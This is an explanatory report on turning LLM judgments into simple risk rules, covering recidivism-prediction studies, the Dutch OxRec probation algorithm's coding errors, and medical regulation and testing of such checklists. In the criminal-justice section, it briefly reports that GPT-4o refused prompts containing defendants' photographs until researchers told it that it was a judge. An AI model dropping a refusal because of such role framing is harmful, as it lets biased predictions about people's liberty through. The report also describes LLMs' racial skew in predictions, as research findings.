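Most of the evidence on how LLMs would perform as teachers in criminal justice is discouraging. In an early test, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gave language models 50 labelled examples from the ProPublica data and asked for predictions about other defendants. The largest models were slightly less fair than COMPAS on the measure used, with no clear trend by model size.

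Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller comparison in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo whether each of 1,000 Broward County defendants would commit another crime within two years. They compared the answers with arrest records, with COMPAS and with the majority vote of 20 members of the public for each defendant. They measured the LLMs' accuracy and their agreement with COMPAS and the public vote, but they did not fit a surrogate, so they could not measure fidelity.

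The best LLMs were almost as accurate as COMPAS, but only when the prompt stated the defendant's race. All three predicted reoffending too often, most of all for Hispanic defendants. Their decisions were also much closer to the public's than to COMPAS's. A rule distilled from one of these LLMs might therefore reproduce something like public opinion about who is dangerous.

The answers also changed for reasons that had nothing to do with the defendant:

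- Adding a photograph changed the predictions, apparently regardless of what it showed.
- GPT-4o refused to answer most prompts with photographs until the researchers told it that it was a judge.
- An instruction to ignore race and avoid discrimination could make the number of "yes" predictions collapse.

Giving the LLMs the COMPAS score or the public's votes made them more accurate, in some cases more accurate than the public. But a court that already has a COMPAS score would gain little from a surrogate that needs it as an input.

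### Asking about one defendant or two

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) tested whether an LLM could provide useful information about reoffending beyond what a court's records already contain. The study used data on 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, in 2002 and 2003. The outcome was a new arrest within four years. The LLM was GPT-4o-mini, which was small and old by the time of the study.

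When the researchers asked about one defendant at a time, the LLM predicted that none of the 1,003 would reoffend. These answers could be distilled into the rule "nobody reoffends", which would have a fidelity of 100% but would be useless for identifying who is likely to reoffend.

They then asked the LLM which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend. They sorted the defendants into ten groups of similar predicted risk and asked about every pair within each group twice, reversing the order the second time because the LLM slightly favoured whoever came first. This took 99,606 questions, about 26 hours and $6. Each defendant's score was the share of their comparisons in which the LLM picked them as riskier.

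The scores now varied, but they added nothing statistically significant to a model that already used the ordinary facts in the records. When asked for reasons, the LLM mostly cited past arrests and convictions. Criminal history often predicts reoffending, but it didn't in this group. Age was the best predictor, and it was weak. The LLM seems to have applied a general pattern to people who didn't fit it.

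The study measured the value of the LLM's predictions against real outcomes. A larger model might do better, but it can't learn much from facts that hardly predict the outcome. The same method did find some useful knowledge in the LLM when the task was to predict pupils' algebra results, where the available facts were much more informative.

The comparison of pairs may be the most useful part of the study for engineers who want to distil an LLM. Even if an LLM gives nearly everyone the same answer, asking it to rank people can produce labels that a scorecard can learn from. Engineers then need to check those labels against outcomes, because a ranking can separate people widely without predicting what happens to them.

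### Do language models predict the right thing?

An LLM can also write the code for a risk model, but then it has to decide what the model should predict. A judge considering bail wants to know the risk if the defendant is released. The records don't show this for people who stayed in jail, because they had little chance of being arrested again. A model trained on everyone's records would tend to rate people like them as safe. Earlier treatment distorts medical outcome data in the same way.

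Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether LLMs detect this kind of problem. They didn't test criminal justice, but they did test a similar setting, a child-welfare hotline that decides which reports to investigate. The hotline needs to know a child's risk if nobody steps in, but the records include many children whom an investigation may have protected. The other settings were healthcare programmes and job training.

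They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic for prediction code, 30 times for each version of the prompt. The code counted as correct if it estimated the risk without intervention, for example by training only on people who hadn't received any. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Setting | Older models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | Newer models, told how decisions affect outcomes |
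| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 99% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always wrote suitable code when the prompt included a plain-language explanation of how the decisions affected the outcomes. Without that explanation, they often mentioned the problem but didn't solve it, as in 57% of their child welfare answers, though most of those answers included a warning that the code didn't estimate the risk without intervention.

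Someone who reads only the explanation could easily assume the code deals with the problem. The correct code also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which the data can't confirm. That assumption would fail for bail if judges detained people because of something they noticed in court that nobody wrote down.

### Is any tool in use distilled from a language model?

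No criminal justice tool in use is publicly known to be distilled from a language model. Police seem to be interested in LLMs mainly for handling text. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to LLMs within five years, and forces are already trying out some of them. Most of the 15 involve transcribing, translating, searching or summarising.

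The task on their list closest to a risk rule is filling in a standard risk-assessment form from a witness interview. The LLM would find the facts, and the form would be used as before. The medical systems that read a note and then apply a fixed score divide the work the same way. The weakness is also the same, because a misread interview would lead to a wrong answer on a form that looks normal.

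### OxRec: a published formula with the wrong code

The best-documented failure of a simple rule in criminal justice involves OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used in about 44,000 cases a year. Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted this published formula to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, rather than distilling it from a model. It adds up a number for each of the person's characteristics and converts the total into a percentage. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117.

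The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics to estimate the chance of any new offence and of a violent one, and it gives a label of low, medium or high risk. Probation officers include the result in their advice to prosecutors and judges.

In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate published its investigation, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). It found three errors in the probation service's software, all of which had been there since the service started using OxRec in 2018:

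- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who weren't in prison, and the other way round. This made the risk too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they hadn't been detained. Because of the swap, they got the right formula by accident.
- It added 0.512 for drug misuse when predicting any new offence, where the published formula adds 0.571.

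The wrong number for drugs did much less damage than the swap. In this type of formula, it would change a 40% risk to about 38%.

The probation service had also dropped two characteristics from the original formula without refitting the rest. One was migration background, because using it would have been direct discrimination. To remove it, the service gave everyone 30.75% of the points for having a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. This keeps the average about right for a population like the Swedish one, but gives every individual the wrong number of points.

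The other was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The software scored everyone as having no such illness, so it underestimated the risk for people who had one. Some of the medical rules described earlier produce the same error when they count an unrecorded symptom as absent.

### How often was the risk wrong?

To measure the effect of all these faults, the inspectorate compared the software with the correct formula on every possible combination of answers, of which there are about 2.9 million:

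| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same risk category as the correct formula | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The top row in effect measures fidelity, with the correct formula as the teacher and the faulty software as the surrogate. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the inspectorate didn't check whether anyone reoffended. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) describes the system as wrong 20% of the time. This is easy to misread as the share of people whose behaviour the system predicted wrongly, which is unknown.

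The inspectorate's English press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), puts the share of wrong assessments at about a quarter. The full report gives 21% for any new offence and 6% for a violent one. All three figures are shares of possible combinations, and rare combinations count as much as common ones, so the share of actual cases with the wrong category could be higher or lower.

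The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. In the simulation, the risk of any new offence was too low for 75% of the combinations, and the inspectorate concluded that the correct category would usually have been higher. But three of OxRec's four answers for length of detention are for six months or more, and the swap lowered the risk for exactly the people with those answers. Those answers may account for three-quarters of the combinations only because the simulation gave each answer equal weight. If most of the people whom probation officers assess haven't been in prison, the software may have overestimated the risk more often than it underestimated it.

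### Why validation didn't catch it

Before the probation service adopted OxRec, the tool had passed a kind of test that many medical rules never get. Its developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and published the results in 2019. According to the inspectorate, OxRec had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and substantially overestimated the risk of reoffending. The developers corrected this by lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same factor.

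The external validation tested the published formula, but the probation service then ran software that calculated something else, so the AUROC of 0.68 doesn't describe the scores the courts received. The service could have found the errors without any data on reoffending. Running a few dozen made-up cases through both the formula and the software would have made the swap obvious.

The same applies to a rule distilled from an LLM. Engineers may measure its fidelity carefully on held-out records before someone else types it into a hospital's computer system. The installed version's fidelity is what matters, so the hospital should repeat the measurement on that version, and again after every software change.

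The inspectorate also found that 11 of the 13 characteristics were defined differently from those in the Swedish data. In Sweden, having a job meant being paid for at least four hours' work a month, while in the Netherlands it also included volunteering and caring for one's children. The developers had warned that such differences might have contributed to the weaker results. Similarly, the SemTree decision tree lost much of its accuracy when a different model answered its questions.

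OxRec was about as readable as a statistical formula can be, and all its numbers were public, which should have made mistakes easy to spot. But the software didn't show probation officers the weights, and for seven years nobody seems to have compared the code with the published formula.

The inspectorate found no coding errors in three simpler tools that the service uses for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. These tools add up whole points, and officers can see the points for each question. That may have helped prevent errors, though three tools are too few to draw a firm conclusion. But the software did not calculate the combined score that the manuals require when officers use more than one of the tools. The labels could also mislead, because "high" starts at a 19.6% risk on one of these tools, STATIC-99R, and at 50% on OxRec's scale for any new offence.

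Using simple points doesn't prevent scoring errors either. PATTERN is a points-based tool that helps determine which US federal prisoners can earn earlier release. A 2021 review for the US Justice Department found scoring errors in it, and the department introduced a corrected version.

### Did people catch the errors?

Probation officers were free to disagree with OxRec, which should have offered some protection. In 2023 and 2024, their final judgment matched its result in 78% of cases. This doesn't show how much they relied on it, since they might have reached many of the same conclusions alone. But the inspectorate found several reasons to worry:

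- A training podcast told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin.
- The software showed OxRec's result immediately before asking for the officer's final judgment.
- Officers had to give reasons for departing from the result.
- Some of the five officers interviewed gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, and it could tip the balance when they were unsure.

A hospital that relies on nurses to overrule a bad triage rule could easily create the same conditions. Asking nurses for their own judgment before showing them the rule's answer would avoid at least one of them.

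### Neighbourhood and income

OxRec still used the person's income level and a score for their neighbourhood. The Dutch human rights institute regards both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality and allows them only under strict conditions. For example, an organisation has to show that they substantially improve the predictions and that it has no reasonable alternative.

The law professor Gijs van Dijck had raised the problem of the neighbourhood score in 2020. The probation service replied that OxRec didn't ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. But it is hard to argue that a score with so little effect substantially improves the predictions. The inspectorate found that the service had never tested OxRec without the two variables, and concluded that using it in its current form was prohibited. The inspectorate didn't measure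 whether OxRec treated people from different backgrounds unequally.

### The suspension

The inspectorate gave the probation service its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. According to the state secretary's letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), officers would meanwhile rely on their structured professional judgment, with a colleague checking the result. The service plans to bring OxRec back after making all the improvements.

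A member of parliament then asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. The new state secretary officially replied that nobody can reconstruct whether officers would have given different advice, let alone whether judges would have decided differently (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*). The director of the probation service told Dutch television that she couldn't rule out wrong releases or longer sentences, but thought them very unlikely.

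Part of this gap was avoidable. If an organisation saves each case's inputs, the rule's answer and the judgment the officer made before seeing that answer, it can later find the cases in which a faulty rule may have changed the officer's mind.

### Is a formula an AI system?

The OxRec case also raised the question of whether a formula this simple falls under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The probation service thought that it didn't, because OxRec doesn't keep learning while in use. The inspectorate disagreed. Under the Act, an AI system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. What matters more is inference, and the inspectorate's argument is that a machine-learning method worked out OxRec's weights from data. (The method was Cox regression, which statisticians have used for decades.)

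By the same reasoning, the three tools for sexual offences aren't AI systems, because people devised their scoring rules. The difference is small, though, since STATIC-99R's developers also used data. They chose its questions by finding which facts were most strongly associated with reoffending, then assigned the points themselves.

The question remains open. In its letter, the ministry promises only that the probation service will examine whether the Act applies to each of its tools. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, a 2026 article in a Dutch law journal, uses OxRec as its example to explore where traditional statistics ends and artificial intelligence begins.

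If the inspectorate is right, a tree or scorecard fitted to an LLM's answers would probably be an AI system when it runs on a computer, however short it is, because software would have worked out its questions or weights. Other cases are harder to classify:

- If an LLM drafts a rule and experts revise and approve it, it isn't clear whether people devised it.
- If staff apply a printed checklist by hand, it may not count as an AI system at all, since the Act's definition covers only machine-based systems. The software that produced the checklist could still count as one.

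The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system, so it would have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Because OxRec was already in use, most of these would apply only from August 2030, but a new tool might have to comply sooner.

Human judgment also affects whether such a tool is legal. The Act bans systems that predict, from profiling alone, whether a person will commit a crime. The inspectorate concluded that the ban doesn't cover OxRec because an officer makes the final assessment and also uses other information. A distilled rule that made the same prediction with no officer involved could lose that exemption, and having an officer simply copy the rule's answer would be a weak defence. Triage rules don't predict crime, so the ban doesn't apply to them, but they may fall under medical device law.

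## How do medical regulators treat rules derived from a model?

Medical regulators mostly judge the tool that staff use, so a hospital that distils a checklist from a frontier model has to show that the checklist itself works, regardless of what it can show about the model. How much evidence it needs depends on what the checklist is for and, in the United States, partly on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. Regulators did not write their regulations with distilled checklists in mind, so applying them takes some interpretation.

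### The American test for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be a device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance whose current version dates from 29 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

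1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

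Nurses count as health professionals but patients and their families don't, so software that directly advises patients or families doesn't qualify for the exemption, however simple it is.

Many checklists could fail the third criterion, because software normally fails it by giving one specific answer instead of a list of options. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

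The fourth criterion is the most important for a readable rule. It includes a time limit because the FDA thinks professionals facing critical, urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. Urgency also worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth this year without changing its overall approach. It still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical.

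### One checklist, two uses

Suppose a hospital distils ten yes-or-no items from an LLM's judgments about patients with breathing problems. The items include age, smoking and a single oxygen reading, and the electronic record adds up the points. Four or more points suggest a referral to a lung specialist in the coming weeks if the patient is in the outpatient clinic, or urgent care if the patient is at the emergency desk.

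| Criterion | In the clinic | At the emergency desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inputs | Passes if the items use single readings or written reports | The same |
| 2. Medical information | Passes if accepted sources support each item | The same |
| 3. Recommendation | Gives one answer, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | Probably fails, as it directs an urgent decision |
| 4. Independent review | Can pass with the right documentation | Fails, as there is no time for a review |
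| Likely result | Little or no device regulation | Medical device |

The FDA's examples divide in the same way. It would not regulate software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, but it would regulate software that does this for acute back pain after an injury. It would not regulate a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate one that predicts them within the next 24 hours. Software that uses a patient's record to raise an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device.

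Regulators would therefore probably be lenient with formulas for ten-year heart risk, like those Han and colleagues fitted to LLMs' answers, but they would not be lenient with a triage rule that runs on a computer, even one with only three questions.

Whether software counts as a device also depends on its inputs. Software can use a single set of vital signs without being a device, but software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings is a device. The cystic fibrosis checklist falls between these cases because one item compares a patient's FEV₁ with the best value in five years. It would probably not count as a device, since the FDA accepts a tool that uses a lung patient's average number of steps per day. However, the agency acknowledges that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum.

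The second criterion could be harder for distilled rules to meet. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of each piece of information. A fitting algorithm keeps an item because it helps predict the teacher's answers, even if no guideline mentions it. AgentScore's creatinine item, which gives no point for the highest levels, would be hard to defend under this criterion. A rule that copies an LLM case by case could easily include a similar item.

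This guidance applies only to software. It doesn't cover a nurse who adds up the points on a printed sheet, although a wrong total would be just as dangerous for the patient.

### What has to be shown, and about which model?

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell users:

- what the software is for, and which patients and professionals it is meant for
- which inputs it needs and how to obtain them
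- how the developers built it, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies
- for each patient, anything that was missing or unexpected in the inputs

A short checklist lets clinicians see part of the basis for a recommendation. The FDA gives the example of a hypothetical mammography tool that learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinics and suggests follow-up options after a breast scan. Its use isn't urgent, but the FDA would still treat it as a device because clinicians can't see which inputs it uses, how the developers selected and separated the cases for building and testing it, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Turning the tool into a checklist would show the inputs and how much each one counted, but nothing about the cases.

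For a distilled checklist, the hospital would have to describe the records the LLM labelled and the separate patients on whom the hospital tested the finished checklist. The FDA asks for a description of "the data relied upon", but it is less clear whether this includes the LLM's training data. Frontier model companies publish few details of that data.

The recommendation about missing inputs would also affect AgentScore's checklists, which count a missing value as zero. To follow the guidance, the software would have to tell the nurse, for example, that nobody checked three of the six items behind a patient's score of one.

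No regulator is publicly known to have accepted agreement with a larger model as evidence that a medical tool works. The FDA's decision-support guidance refers to clinical studies and doesn't mention agreement with another model. If the checklist is a medical device, the most common way to bring it to market in the US is to show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. The larger model could be used for that comparison only if it were itself a legally marketed medical device, and an LLM sold for general use is not.

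In principle, a checklist's agreement with an LLM could support a claim about the checklist's accuracy. By the lower limit given earlier, if the LLM is right for 97% of patients and the checklist agrees with it on 98% of the same patients, the checklist must be right for at least 95%.

Anyone who has the outcomes needed to measure the LLM's accuracy can measure the checklist's accuracy directly on the same patients. The checklist's fidelity to the LLM would help estimate its accuracy only if the LLM had been validated elsewhere, on data the hospital can't get. That estimate would then assume that the LLM is equally accurate for the hospital's own patients, which the hospital couldn't confirm.

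Authorisation as a device doesn't guarantee strong evidence either. By a 2026 count, only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated three of the 1,357 on patient-centred outcomes. A hospital that carefully tested its own checklist against patient outcomes could easily know more about the checklist than about a device it had bought.

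### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and took comments on it until 19 October. The paper is an early request for opinions and is not yet draft guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in it, on subjects including risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale and AI agents.

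The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). One is how strongly the software directs its user towards an action, or whether it acts alone. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Neither scale measures the model's size or readability, so an LLM and a ten-item checklist that give a triage nurse the same advice would rate about the same on both.

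A fixed checklist contains no generative AI once it is finished, so the framework might not apply to it at all. Two tools with similar risks could then face different requirements because one of them used an LLM only during development.

The FDA also asks about "master files", in which the developer of a large general-purpose model could give the agency information about the model for use when other companies build devices on it. This could help answer the question about the teacher's data. But filing one wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out, and each device's maker would still have to show independently that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA treated distilled rules in the same way, a hospital could refer to a file about the teacher but would still need its own evidence about the checklist.

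### A federal label for prediction tools

In another American scheme, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has paid more attention to where a rule comes from. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* (2024) divides decision-support tools into two kinds. A predictive tool uses algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. An evidence-based tool is a non-predictive tool that staff see during their normal work and that is meant to influence a patient's care.

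Complexity doesn't determine the category. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* explains that a predictive tool can be an algebraic equation, while SOFA, the sepsis-related score mentioned earlier, counts as evidence-based because it rests on expert consensus. Four checklists with exactly the same ten items could therefore fall into different categories:

| How the checklist was made | Likely category |
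| --- | --- |
| An algorithm fitted it to an LLM's answers | Predictive |
| An algorithm fitted it to patients' outcomes | Predictive |
| A committee of doctors wrote it from guidelines | Evidence-based |
| An LLM drafted it and a committee approved it | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the LLM learned from training data, but nobody fitted the checklist itself to data. ONC left such decisions to the developer and didn't assess individual tools. The Dutch inspectorate's argument about OxRec also depended on whether a method had derived the weights from data.

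From January 2025, a predictive tool in certified software had to come with 31 "source attributes", a kind of label. The label covered who built the tool, who paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performed, its known risks and how the developer would monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

ONC required software with evidence-based tools to let users record electronically what they did with a recommendation, such as accepting or overriding it. It didn't require this for predictive tools, although a hospital would probably want the same record for a distilled checklist.

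The label requirement also had a large gap, because developers had to fill in the label only for tools they supplied as part of their certified software. If a hospital distilled its own checklist and added it to the record system, the system's developer did not have to describe it.

### What the 2026 rule changed

ONC has removed both the labels and the risk-management requirement, effective 28 December 2026. It did so in a larger deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), whose stated aims are to reduce the burden on developers, give them more flexibility and support innovation. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC dropped much of the overhaul it had first proposed. But ONC kept the removal of the labels, which *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic,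 2026) lists among the main changes.

In proposing to remove the labels, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most commenters opposed the removal, and some replied that the labels were meant for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read the labels at the bedside, but recommends that hospitals now write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update.

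The objection is persuasive for distilled rules. A triage nurse has little use for the teacher model's name or the date of its answers, but whoever decides whether to refit the checklist after the LLM changes needs both.

The anti-discrimination rule is the main one that applies to tools outside the FDA's device rules. It requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule covers tools that aren't automated, so unlike the FDA's guidance, it applies to a printed checklist. It doesn't require hospitals to check whether the checklist is accurate overall or agrees with the model that produced it.

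### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and in class III if such a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale.

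If the ten-item checklist ran on a computer, either use would probably make it a medical device in Europe, and the emergency version could be in the highest risk class. A hospital that makes a tool only for its own patients can avoid many of the requirements if it meets certain conditions, including justifying why no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs.

European guidance on software divides clinical evidence into three parts:

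- a scientifically valid link between the software's output and the patient's condition
- proof that the software reliably produces the intended output from its inputs
- proof that the output is clinically useful for the intended patients

Fidelity might help with the second of these, if the developer defines the intended output as the teacher's answer. Even a checklist that reproduced its teacher's answers perfectly would still need separate evidence of the link to the condition and the benefit to patients.

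The AI Act adds duties if the checklist counts as an AI system, a question the OxRec case did not settle. Under the Act, AI in a device that a notified body must assess is high-risk, and so is AI used for emergency patient triage. The Act as passed in 2024 applies the high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay that date to August 2028.

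Developers of high-risk systems have to manage the quality of their training data, including how they label it. Because an LLM produces the labels for a distilled checklist, its developers would probably have to document which model they used, what they asked it and how they checked the answers, even though that model never runs in the hospital.

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 regulations based on older European rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats decision software as a device if it performs even a simple calculation, but not if it only displays a paper document on a screen. A scanned copy of the ten-item checklist would therefore be outside the rules, while a version that adds up the points would probably be covered. Much of this software is currently in the lowest class, where manufacturers can assess their own products,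 but the MHRA plans to move some of it into stricter classes.

### Should readable rules get lighter review?

American law already treats some readable tools more leniently, and there is a reasonable argument for extending that leniency. A clinician can check a ten-item checklist in a minute. Ten yes-or-no items have only 1,024 possible combinations, so software could list the checklist's answer to each one, and clinicians could look for answers that make no sense. Nobody can test an LLM that reads free text this completely. A checklist also stays the same until someone edits it, whereas a vendor can update an LLM overnight.

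The objection is that a readable rule doesn't show where its thresholds came from. The first question in the example decision tree was whether the patient's oxygen saturation was below 92%. A nurse can understand that question and answer it correctly, but a threshold of 90% or 94% would have looked just as sensible. The 92% might have come from a guideline, from the outcomes of several thousand patients, or from an LLM that would have answered differently if the engineers had asked for free text instead of a letter.

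People who read rules can catch some errors, such as the reversed warning signs in the heart disease rules. Slightly wrong numbers are much harder to spot, and so are correct numbers in the wrong place, as with OxRec's swapped formulas.

The objection seems stronger when a mistake could cause serious harm. Readability can reasonably shorten the review of a tool's logic, but it doesn't show how patients fare when staff follow the tool. The FDA's criteria largely reflect this difference, since even a transparent tool needs information about its data and validation to qualify for the exemption, and tools for urgent decisions don't qualify at all. Enforcement is weaker. Developers normally decide for themselves whether their software meets the four criteria, so the FDA may never see the information meant to justify the exemption.

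A hospital could make its own review easier by recording the source of each threshold next to the item. For the oxygen question, the entry might read "92%: fitted to the answers of one LLM on 4,000 records, March 2026; not yet tested against outcomes".

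## How have hospitals tested rules derived from models?

A hospital can compare a distilled rule with the teacher model's answers, clinicians' judgments, and patient outcomes. No hospital appears to have published all three comparisons for the same rule, or to have put a rule distilled from a frontier model into use. The closest published cases involve rules taken from smaller models, rules that LLMs wrote or edited, and a seizure score that an algorithm derived from patient data without a teacher model.

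### The usual order of tests

Hospitals normally begin with tests that can't affect anyone's care:

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it can find | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code check | Runs made-up cases through the installed software and the written rule | Typing errors, swapped formulas, wrong units | A rule that is wrong on paper |
| Retrospective test | Applies the rule to past patients | Low fidelity or accuracy, gaps between groups | Facts that staff recorded too late to use |
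| External validation | Applies the rule to patients from another place or period | Dependence on one hospital's patients or habits | Problems at a third hospital |
| Silent trial | Runs the rule on live cases and hides the output | Missing inputs, too many alarms | How staff respond |
| Prospective study | Lets staff use the rule and follows the patients | Effects on care | Rare harms |
| Monitoring after launch | Tracks alarms, overrides and missed cases | Gradual or sudden changes | The cause of a change |

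The code check takes the least work, and it would have caught OxRec's swapped formulas. The made-up cases should include missing values and values just below, at and just above each threshold. The software and the written rule should give the same result in every case.

A retrospective test can make a rule look better than it is. For example, a triage record may include an oxygen reading that a nurse added an hour after the patient arrived. In a silent trial, the rule runs as patients arrive, so it would have to work without that reading.

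A silent trial is also the easiest place to make all three comparisons. If engineers send the same live cases to the teacher model, the hospital gets the rule's answer, the teacher's answer and the nurse's decision, made without seeing either answer. The hospital learns the outcomes later, although the nurse's decision may have affected them.

Only a live test shows what staff do with the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where an LLM had advised the staff in 2024. The LLM had given actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and in 67 of them the advice appeared in the final notes. A silent trial could have found the harmful advice but not whether staff used it in their notes. The LLM also fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. The study compared the model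 itself with physicians' judgments and did not test a rule.

### How many patients does a test need?

For a triage rule, the most important figure is sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that it catches. If p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error, the number of emergencies needed for a 95% confidence interval is about:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within 3 percentage points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03², or about 203 true emergencies. If 2% of patients are emergencies, it needs about 10,150 patients to find that many. A department that sees 50,000 patients a year would take about eleven weeks to reach that number.

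The hospital needs 203 emergencies from each subgroup it wants to judge separately. If a group makes up 5% of patients and has the same rate of emergencies, the hospital would need 203,000 patients, or about four years of visits. It would do better to search older records for emergencies in that group, or to pool data with other hospitals.

Someone also has to find out which patients were true emergencies. Suppose the rule flags 1,000 of the 10,150 patients, catching 193 emergencies and missing 10. Clinicians could read the records of all 1,000 flagged patients, but the 10 missed emergencies are among the other 9,150. A random sample of 500 of those would contain about 0.5 missed emergencies on average. A more practical method is to review the unflagged patients who had an event that the hospital records for everyone, such as admission to intensive care within a day.

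Estimating how many of the teacher's emergencies the rule catches, with the same precision, also takes about 203 of them.

Small numbers also limit monitoring. The same department would see about 83 emergencies a month, and a rule with 95% sensitivity would miss about four of them. If sensitivity fell to 90%, it would miss about eight. But even at 95% sensitivity, there would be a 6% chance of eight or more misses in a given month, so staff would need several months of data to be sure that sensitivity had fallen.

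### Alert rules at Vanderbilt

The published work closest in method to distillation comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The hospital's electronic record system shows staff alerts, such as a warning against prescribing certain painkillers in pregnancy, but staff ignore most of them. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) looked for rules that would stop the useless alerts from appearing.

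Researchers trained models to predict whether staff would accept an alert, using 2,991,823 alerts from 2019 and 2020. The best model, a set of boosted trees, reached an AUROC of 0.919. They used three methods to produce if-then rules describing when staff were unlikely to accept an alert. One rule was to stop showing the pregnancy warning on the postpartum ward, where patients have already given birth.

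The group had earlier built a model that could suppress 54.1% of medication alerts while hiding only 0.9% of the alerts that staff would have accepted. But it was hard to see how the model worked, and difficult to fit it into a record system that runs on rules.

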